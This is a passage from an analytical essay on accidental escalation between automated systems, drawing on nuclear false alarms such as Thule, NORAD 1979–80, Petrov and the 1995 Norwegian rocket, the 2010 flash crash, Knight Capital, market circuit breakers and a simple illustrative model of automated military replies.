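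Weapon crews find it harder to recognise a failure they have not rehearsed, and Patriot crews still struggled to do so in tests years after 2003. Unannounced drills with varied faults might help, because crews would see errors more often and have a reason to keep checking. The drills would have to run on a simulator or a disconnected battery, because a crew that expects planted errors on a live screen may dismiss a real missile as another test.

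## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

Officers who supervise nuclear warning systems may go years without seeing an attack, but they often see false signs of one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,850 conferences, about seven a day, to discuss signals from their missile-warning sensors or changes to them. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 that concerned a possible threat to North America. Four of those led to a conference of more senior officers. Nobody had ever taken the next step, which would have brought in the president.

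Five alarms are well enough documented to sort by cause.

| Alarm | What the equipment registered | What it reported | Main reason for doubt | Did it work as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Greenland | Radar echoes from the rising Moon | A missile attack | No predicted points of impact | Yes, but nobody had allowed for the Moon |
| 1979, United States | No missiles; test data had entered the live computers | A mass attack | Satellites and radars showed nothing | The computers apparently did; test procedures failed |
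| 1980, United States | No missiles; a chip had altered a message | Changing numbers of missiles, from 2 to 2,020 | Sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense | No, a part failed |
| 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Five missile launches | Too few missiles for a real attack | Apparently, but its design did not allow for a rare alignment |
| 1995, Russia | A research rocket | A possible missile attack | Probably satellites that showed no mass launch | Yes |

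### The Moon over Greenland

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of three radar stations meant to give at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, Ray summarizes the 1957 requirements as calling for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but does not mention the Moon.

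The radar station at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on October 1, 1960. Four days later the Moon rose into its beams. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, while an echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's range would take about three hundredths of a second. On the screens the two looked the same, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. The alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, went to its highest level.

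In Ray's account, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no points of impact. In *Time*'s more dramatic account, bombers waited on their runways until Brainerd Holmes, an engineer who had worked on the radars, got out of bed, heard the signals described by telephone and realised what they were. Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that accounts range from calm checking to near panic. Ray's is the better documented, but Ray, as an official historian, had some reason to play down the confusion.

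The original plan for Thule included a second kind of radar to track individual objects and reduce false alarms. Budget limits delayed it, and crews did not finish the first tracking radar until July 1961. The station was therefore working as built when it reported the Moon, but it lacked equipment that might have helped.

Engineers soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer. Passing vehicles then caused false alarms by interfering with the receivers, and later satellites and their fragments caused more. Each fix addressed only the most recent problem. Real objects also prompted two of the four senior conferences of 1979 and 1980. One was a spent rocket falling out of orbit, and the other was a missile from a Soviet training exercise. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that such errors could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

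### Petrov and the five missiles

The designers of the Soviet warning satellites tried hard to avoid false alarms. They aimed the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and the long path through the air would weaken light from clouds. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected unusually strong sunlight into the sensor. The computer reported one launch, then four more. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before.

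Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the satellites. Relations with the United States were especially bad because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov later said he and his crew were "in a state of shock" for 15 seconds, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. In less than five minutes he decided the alarm was false and reported this to his superiors.

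His main reason was the number of missiles. He had heard repeatedly that the United States would begin with a massive strike, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, which could do little damage. He also doubted the satellite system, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), and he spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He had no quick way to prove he was right. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, recounts that he waited 23 minutes to find out.

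Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But Peace Magazine reports that it had already gone automatically to the general staff, which fits better with specialists' descriptions of the Soviet system. If so, Petrov could not have withheld the alert, and his contribution was to tell the people who received it that it was wrong.

Whether Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as the popular story has it, depends on what Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the attack or said nothing. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision. Some specialists argue that Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so a warning could at most have led the general staff to issue a preliminary command, which would have prepared the missiles for launch but left them in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet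 soil.

Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who studied US and Soviet command systems, believed that launching on warning became central to Soviet plans as the Soviet warning system improved. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, reports both possibilities and says no definitive information is available. A launch on Petrov's word alone seems unlikely, but a preliminary command would have removed a safeguard at a tense moment, and Petrov could not know how his superiors would react.

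His reasoning was right that night, but it depended on how many clouds reflected sunlight. Forden points out that if the satellites had reported hundreds of launches, Soviet leaders might have fired by mistake. The same reasoning would not have helped in the next Russian alarm, which involved a single rocket.

### A research rocket from Norway

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 930 miles and flew away from Russia. Russian radar crews thought it resembled an American Trident missile on its way to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere, which would blind their radars before a larger attack. An attack of that kind would be expected to begin with a single missile.

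President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his "nuclear football", a device for conferring with military advisers during a possible attack. Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. But he argues that Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack. That makes it doubtful that Russia was poised to launch, and Forden cites no order to prepare for one.

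The radars in this case correctly detected and tracked a real rocket, but they could not determine its purpose. The organisers had given notice of the launch beforehand, which evidently did not prevent the alarm. A reliable way to get such notices to the radar crews might have prevented it, though better radars would not have.

### Test data and a faulty chip

The two best-known American false alarms had causes inside the warning system. On November 9, 1979, data for a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers during software tests, and screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Land-based missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

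Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm the attack. Many accounts say that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and quotes NORAD's commander as saying that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but did not get one because there was not enough money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

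The second alarm, on June 3, 1980, lasted longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. Eastern time, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

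Hart and Goldwater found that every command post rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm continued anyway, and at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior officers. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off as part of the routine that followed. NORAD did not give its formal "no" until 2:54, and the conference ended three minutes later.

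Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of the outgoing messages. The chip malfunctioned, but the design of the message made a small fault look like a nuclear attack. Engineers later gave the test message a different format. Some doubt about the cause remains because screens had also shown 9,000 missiles on May 28 and six on June 6, and changing zeros to twos would not produce those numbers.

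The title of the Archive's study refers to one of these alarms. A 3 a.m. call about 250 Soviet missiles woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, dated this to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call better because, according to Forden, the 1979 alarm started shortly before 9 a.m.

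### How launch on warning could start a cascade

A state that launches on warning fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Supporters say this deters an attack on missile silos, because the silos would be empty when the warheads arrived. But leaders must decide whether to launch based on sensor data alone. The Archive's documents give approximate warning times for American systems of the 1960s and 1970s. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch.

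| Source of warning | Minutes of warning | Minutes left after subtracting seven |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, for missiles launched from Soviet territory | 25 to 30 | 18 to 23 |
| Arctic radars, for the same missiles | About 15 | About 8 |
| Coastal radars, for missiles from nearby submarines | 3 to 7 | None |

In the remaining time, officers would have to check the data, reach the president, explain the choices and send the order. Wright estimates that the president would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide. On June 3, 1980, 32 minutes passed between the first false reading and the end of the last conference, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States.

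A false alarm can spread because each side watches the other's forces. Suppose one country sends up its command aircraft and readies its bombers after a false warning. The other sees these preparations and raises its own alert, which looks to the first country like confirmation. Unlike bombers, ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch. If one country launches them, the other receives a real warning and has only minutes to respond. A policy of launching on warning thus tightens the coupling between the two countries' warning systems, which their designers never tested together.

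American forces took the first of these steps in 1979 and 1980, but there is no evidence that Soviet forces took the second. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but the Archive could not establish whether Soviet intelligence had detected it or Moscow had only read about it in American newspapers. When reporters asked a Pentagon official in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction on the Soviet side, the official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

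Officials argued for decades about the option of launching missiles on warning of an attack. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, supported the option as a deterrent, and it stayed in the war plan. President Reagan directed that the United States not rely on it irrevocably but keep Soviet planners uncertain. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar option, according to the National Security Archive. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting each side to about 500 warheads on alert would not reduce the risk, because Russian forces would remain almost as vulnerable to a first strike.

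### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. The National Security Archive, which relies on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, calls it semi-automatic, though popular accounts often describe it as a doomsday machine that can start a nuclear war by itself. A few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets only after certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. The rockets would then transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

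If this is accurate, an echo from the Moon or a reflection from clouds could not have set off Perimeter alone, since it also needed explosions and a decision by people. The main worry is that only a few people, cut off from everyone else, would have made that decision. But leaders who trusted the system to retaliate would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The Archive says Perimeter may have been in use as late as the early 1990s and that only Russian records could settle how it developed. This evidence does not support confident claims about how automatic the system is today.

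### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and no inspections check whether the countries follow them.

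The 2022 promise is broader because it covers the information that leaders receive as well as their decision. In Podvig's account of June 1980, people made every decision but gave great weight to a screen of random numbers, even though other screens showed that no missiles were coming. If an AI program had produced a plausible assessment instead of obvious nonsense, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because its staff might not have known how the program reached that assessment. A promise about only the final decision also leaves room for AI advisers, whose behaviour researchers have begun to test in nuclear wargames.

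### How much the safe endings prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting bomber engines is far from launching missiles but is still a reaction to a nonexistent attack.

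The staff's performance was also mixed. On June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false missiles appeared again, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their aircraft. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had dismissed the warning. The duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any indication of attack, so the person in the loop acted much as an automatic switch would have. The command later told its officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before acting.

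Five alarms without a launch are too few to show that the risk is low. The 95 percent test used for weapon trials cannot rule out a 45 percent chance of a launch at each alarm. The 147 possible threats, which also passed without a launch, suggest a much lower chance, at most about 2 percent each by the same test, but most of them were far less alarming than a screen showing many incoming missiles.

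If one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count it, so historians would find no such war in the record whether the danger had been small or large. A limited mistaken launch would probably have left witnesses, so the absence of one is some evidence of safety. Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction by hiding alarms that people caught. The public did not learn of the May 1980 incident for decades, and before June 1980 NORAD did not record its equipment's random errors, which it thought happened two or three times a year.

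These cases are good evidence that warning equipment can work correctly and still mislead, and that people can catch the error. But the people who caught it usually had several minutes and a second kind of sensor to consult, and no machine would have fired if they had done nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had far less time and information.

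## Automated trading: crashes that outran their supervisors

During the nuclear false alarms, launching a missile still required a human decision. On stock and futures exchanges, programs trade without human approval and react to one another's orders within thousandths of a second. Exchanges record those orders, so researchers can reconstruct a crash in much more detail than a battle. People who fear a flash war often cite the American market crash of May 6, 2010, because it is a real case of automated systems reacting to one another and producing a result that nobody seems to have wanted.

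### The crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were already falling that day, partly on rumours that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Selling the contracts would offset losses on shares the company owned.

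A program did the selling, with instructions to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes these instructions from a joint report by the staffs of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

| Eastern time | Event |
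|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls from 1,113 to 1,056, or 5.12 percent |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade for one cent |
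| 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the drop |

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-mini futures in Chicago while selling the matching shares or funds, which spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

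High-frequency traders avoid holding large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these and similar short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the program had 75,000 to sell. Once the traders had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they began trading contracts among themselves. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the pause but increased their net holdings by only about 200.

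Each resale counted as trading volume, so the program sold faster. Suppose that other business accounts for *B* contracts a minute and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. The program's selling rate *s* then settles where

*s = 0.09 × (B + m × s), which gives s = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09m)*

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells anything (*m* = 1), the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells about 1,640 a minute, and at ten times it sells 9,000. Above about 11 times, it sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts. Real traders would not resell at a constant rate, and these numbers are invented, but they show how the program could speed up without any new buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

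### Why the program worked as designed

The program sold all 75,000 contracts under the rule its users had given it. The rule made sense as long as heavy trading meant that many people wanted to buy. That is usually true, but on May 6 much of the trading came from firms trying to sell what they had just bought. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) reports that two sales of similar size in earlier months took five and six hours. This one took about 20 minutes. A minimum price or a minimum duration would have slowed it.

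There is little sign that other firms' programs malfunctioned either. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way throughout. CME Group, which owns the exchange, wrote in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) that the exchange's automatic controls also "operated as designed."

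There may have been one fault elsewhere. In a different paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found that published reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell further and further behind as prices dropped, so traders who relied on them were looking at old prices. They could not tell whether the delay frightened buyers away or only resulted from the rush.

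Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, since both are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow describes systems prone to normal accidents in the same terms, and the crash fits his description better than many of the military cases do.

### How much the sale explains

CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. Neither figure rules out the program as a cause. The sale took about 20 minutes, so its share of the day's trading hardly matters, and the program was built to stay near 9 percent of volume however disorderly the market became. CME Group also had an interest in how the crash was explained, because it happened on its exchange.

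A better objection comes from estimating how far such a sale should move prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva calibrated a model on about 400,000 orders that institutions placed from 2001 to 2005 to move money between share portfolios. It predicts a fall of 0.61 percent, about an eighth of what happened. They suggest that speed explains the gap, since this sale ran about 15 times faster than the earlier ones. But multiplying the estimate by 15 gives a fall of about 9 percent, which is more than the actual fall. Under the model, the sale could therefore have caused a small part of the crash or all of it, depending on how much speed matters.

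The program had sold about 35,000 contracts, at some 2,600 a minute, when the exchange paused trading. It sold the other 40,000 in the next five or six minutes, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while the E-mini was rising. So heavy selling pushed prices down only while buyers were staying away.

Researchers disagree about why buyers left. In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in one market. They also dispute a claim by the data company Nanex that the program only offered contracts and waited for takers. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were to sell immediately at whatever price was available.

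In 2015 American prosecutors blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. This resembles what Scharre calls behavioral hacking, because a spoofer exploits how other people's programs react. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash, because the suspicious orders were at prices far from the current one, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices on the days they sampled. They find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data, though they concede that any of millions of actions that day might have set off a crash in an unstable market.

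The regulators' account has held up fairly well as a description of how the crash unfolded, but less well as a claim that one sale caused it. Chilton (2010), one of the CFTC's own commissioners, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The regulators' account is also not fully independent of the academic work, since it drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper.

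### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The case is useful for what happened after people noticed the problem, but because the software malfunctioned, it is not evidence about failures caused by bad assumptions. The facts below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

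Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on August 1, that server received the signal, started Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, and their prices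 moved by over 10 percent.

An hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had begun e-mailing staff warnings that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions totalling about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

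Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a reasonable step if that code was to blame, but this set off Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC wrote that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, cutting the connection after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million, though the true saving is uncertain because the rate probably changed when more servers failed. The experiments on drivers suggested that understanding a situation takes longer than reacting to it. Knight's staff tried to understand Power Peg before cutting the connection, although they didn't need to.

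Knight had also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not review its other controls. Engineers at Thule had similarly removed the Moon's echoes and then met the next source of false alarms. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule that requires brokers to limit the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

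### Circuit breakers and price bands

The five-second pause in 2010 came from a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger another, starting a cascade. Before executing a cascade, the exchange's computer checked whether it would move the E-mini by more than six points, and if so, it stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price.

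The pause came only after the E-mini had lost 57 points in five minutes, presumably because the price fell in steps too small to trigger the rule sooner. It also covered only the futures market. More than three minutes after that market reopened, Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

The pause may have ended the crash, but this is less certain than many accounts imply. Prices began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, and five seconds is a long time for a trading program. But shortly after the pause, the delay in the SPY trade reports reached 90 seconds, and the system began to label them as late. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the recovery also followed this labeling. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were old, or the pause may have been needed for the reports to catch up.

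Regulators soon added circuit breakers for individual stocks. Under the first version, any S&P 500 stock that moved 10 percent or more within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. That rule would have halted trading in Accenture, but a 5 percent fall like the E-mini's would not have triggered it. From 2013 the exchanges replaced these breakers with price bands, called Limit Up-Limit Down. The bands lie above and below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside them. If the price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The bands can therefore block a one-cent trade, whereas the earlier breakers acted only after the price had moved.

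The first severe test came on August 24, 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening on fears about China's economy. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* places all these halts in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. This is probably a mistake, because an SEC commissioner quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cited an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in such funds, about 85 percent of the total. The 1,278 halts would then cover both funds and individual shares.

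Halts can make a fund's price less accurate. Normally, if a fund trades below the value of the shares it holds, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell those shares until the gap closes. When the exchange has halted some of the shares, arbitrageurs cannot sell them or know what the fund is worth. Many then stop buying the fund, so its price falls further and may reach the limit of its own price band, triggering another halt. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning.

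The Trade reports that SEC staff blamed trading rules and opening procedures for making matters worse. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, described the same 88-page study as purely factual, with little or no conjecture and no recommendations. So it is reasonable to believe that the halts added to the disorder, but nobody has measured by how much. National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) mentions another problem found by the study: exchanges had no uniform approach to such conditions. Even the NYSE, which had praised the bands as an improvement, said the morning had shown a need to strengthen the market's operation. The SEC (2017) later analyzed how halts in shares had affected linked options and futures, and described the method as suitable for exploratory work.

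A separate breaker stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. It went off on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Trading resumed each time without a repeat of the 2010 crash, but on March 16 the index still closed about 12 percent down. This fits the idea that pauses help when buyers are confused or absent but do little when the bad news is real. The evidence is weak, because nobody can know how those days would have gone without the breaker.

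### How far the comparison with war holds

Traders on an exchange accept common rules before they trade, so they know roughly when the exchange will pause trading and how it will reopen. Rival armed forces keep their weapons' rules secret, and they have no equivalent of the auction an exchange uses to reopen after a halt. They could agree on some rules in advance, but they would have to do so while preparing to fight each other.

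The exchange in Chicago could also halt all E-mini trading at once. No one can do this in war, where each side can pause only its own weapons and may be attacked while it does. Central control is limited in markets too. Shares continued to fall in 2010 after the futures had paused, and in October 2016 the British pound, which banks and funds trade in many places at once, also had a flash crash. War is more like these cases than like a single exchange.

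After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they judged erroneous, and most prices had recovered within half an hour. Markets cannot undo every mistake, as Knight's losses showed, and a missile strike cannot be undone at all. Some earlier steps in a military crisis, such as sending crews to their bombers, can be reversed, so a pause would be much more useful before the first shot than after it.

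Investigators could identify the participants because the exchange recorded the account behind every trade. The regulators still took until September 30, 2010, to publish their findings, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and prosecutors did not publicly accuse Sarao until 2015, almost five years after the crash. In a clash between automated forces, each government would have its own records and perhaps some intercepted signals, and it would have minutes or hours to decide whether the other side had meant to attack.

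The most important difference between a market crash and a military clash is the participants' motives. In a crash, anyone who believes that shares are too cheap can profit by buying them, and that buying helps end the crash. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's explanation, very fast selling makes traders expect terrible news, and prices rebound when the news does not arrive. A pause in trading helps because it gives traders time to notice that there is no such news. An enemy may want the fighting to continue and use a pause to reload, move forces or strike first. If neither government wants a war, both have a reason to stop, but each needs to believe that the other will stop too.

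Holding back is usually safer in a military crisis than in a market crash. When a frightened trader withdraws from a falling market, this protects the trader's own firm but removes a buyer, which deepens the fall. A frightened commander who orders weapons to hold fire removes a source of attacks, and this usually calms the crisis unless the enemy really is attacking.

Autonomous weapons can have the same feedback problem as the selling program, whose rule depended on a measurement that its own actions helped to raise. A drone that treats a burst of radar activity as preparation for an attack has this weakness if the radars are switching on because the drone is approaching. More drones would then provoke more radar activity, which would look like more evidence of hostility. Testing one drone against a fixed set of radars would not reveal this, just as the selling program would have looked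 harmless in a test where other traders did not react to it.

Knight's lesson applies almost unchanged to autonomous weapons because it concerns one organisation and its own machines. A limit that stops a system automatically needs no central operator and no cooperation from an enemy. A navy could, without telling anyone, cap how many missiles its drones may launch in a minute. The cap would have a drawback that Knight would not have faced, because it would also apply during a real attack, when the drones might need to fire faster.

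## Models and wargames of escalation between automated forces

Financial exchanges keep records that show how trading programs react to one another. Nobody has comparable records for rival armed forces, so researchers who study flash war must use invented scenarios, arithmetic and games. These can show which assumptions matter most, but they are weak evidence about how likely such a war is.

### How a flash war might start

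Suppose two navies are patrolling the same strait during a crisis. Jamming disables the navigation of a surveillance drone from country A, and the drone drifts toward a warship from country B. The warship's radar shows a small, fast, approaching object that doesn't respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. The ship's defences are in automatic mode because a real missile would leave only seconds to respond, and they shoot the drone down.

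Before the crisis, A's commanders wrote a red line into their software. If anyone fires on one of their drones, armed drones nearby attack the radar that guided the shot. Two armed drones now attack the warship's radar, and the warship shares its data with every other B ship in the strait. B's commanders have also set a red line, which permits all their ships to fire on A's drones if one ship is attacked. The ships fire in several places at once, and A's software classifies the pattern as a planned offensive.

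Two minutes may pass after the first shot before any officer on either side hears of this. By then, A's screens show an unprovoked attack on a drone that had lost its way, and B's show a strike on a ship that was defending itself. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. No weapon has malfunctioned. A leader who orders a halt must do so while the other side still seems to be attacking.

Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional, much larger version of this story. Governments hand control of tens of millions of drones to AI, and leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their red lines and encode them in the drones. The automated counterattacks are excessive, and each one crosses another red line. Leaders who try to reverse course look weak at home, and almost everyone dies. Critch and Tsimerman do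 not estimate how likely this is, and their ending requires governments to give up nearly all control of their forces. Their more useful idea is that leaders may choose red lines to impress a rival without working out how those lines would interact with the rival's.

### A simple model of replies

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each attack provokes an average of *k* automated replies after a delay of *d* seconds, and that people stop the exchange after *T* seconds. Then

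*attacks in round n = kⁿ, and number of rounds = T ÷ d*

With a delay of 10 seconds and a halt at 120 seconds, there are 12 rounds.

| Replies per attack (*k*) | Attacks in the twelfth round | Total replies in 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 386 |
| 2.0 | 4,096 | 8,190 |

If *k* is below 1, the exchange usually dies out before anyone has to stop it. Above 1, it grows until something stops it, so a quick halt prevents many more attacks. At a *k* of 1.5, stopping after 60 seconds instead of 120 would cut the total from 386 replies to 31. If people took five minutes, as they did on the Gettysburg, the formula would give about 190,000 attacks in the last round, more than any navy could carry out.

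To see what changes *k*, it helps to break it into parts:

*k = units that learn of the attack × share of them able and permitted to reply × shots per reply*

If ten units learn of an attack and 15 percent of them can reply, firing once each, the attack triggers an average of 1.5 replies (*k* = 1.5). If the network alerts only five units, *k* falls to 0.75. Sharing data can therefore make a cascade worse, although the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had too little shared data. A good network may make a first mistake less likely but increase its consequences if it happens.

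Rules of engagement can lower *k* directly. If only the unit under attack may fire back, and only once, *k* cannot exceed 1. If automated systems may shoot only at incoming missiles, *k* is close to zero, because destroying a missile does not normally give the other side a new reason to retaliate.

Growth also stops when launchers run out of missiles or targets move out of range. In the case with a *k* of 1.5, suppose each side has 160 missiles within reach. The side that fired first would have only 57 left for the twelfth round, when the formula requires 130. The shortage limits the exchange, but the two sides would have fired more than 300 missiles by the end of that round.

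The ten-second delay suits drones fighting at close range or systems that respond to a launch without waiting for the impact. A missile flying at 300 metres a second needs more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so supervisors would have time to step in if each side waited until it was hit before responding. Cyber and electronic warfare are much faster. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, argued in a 2020 article that defenders in those fields must let programs react without a person in the loop.

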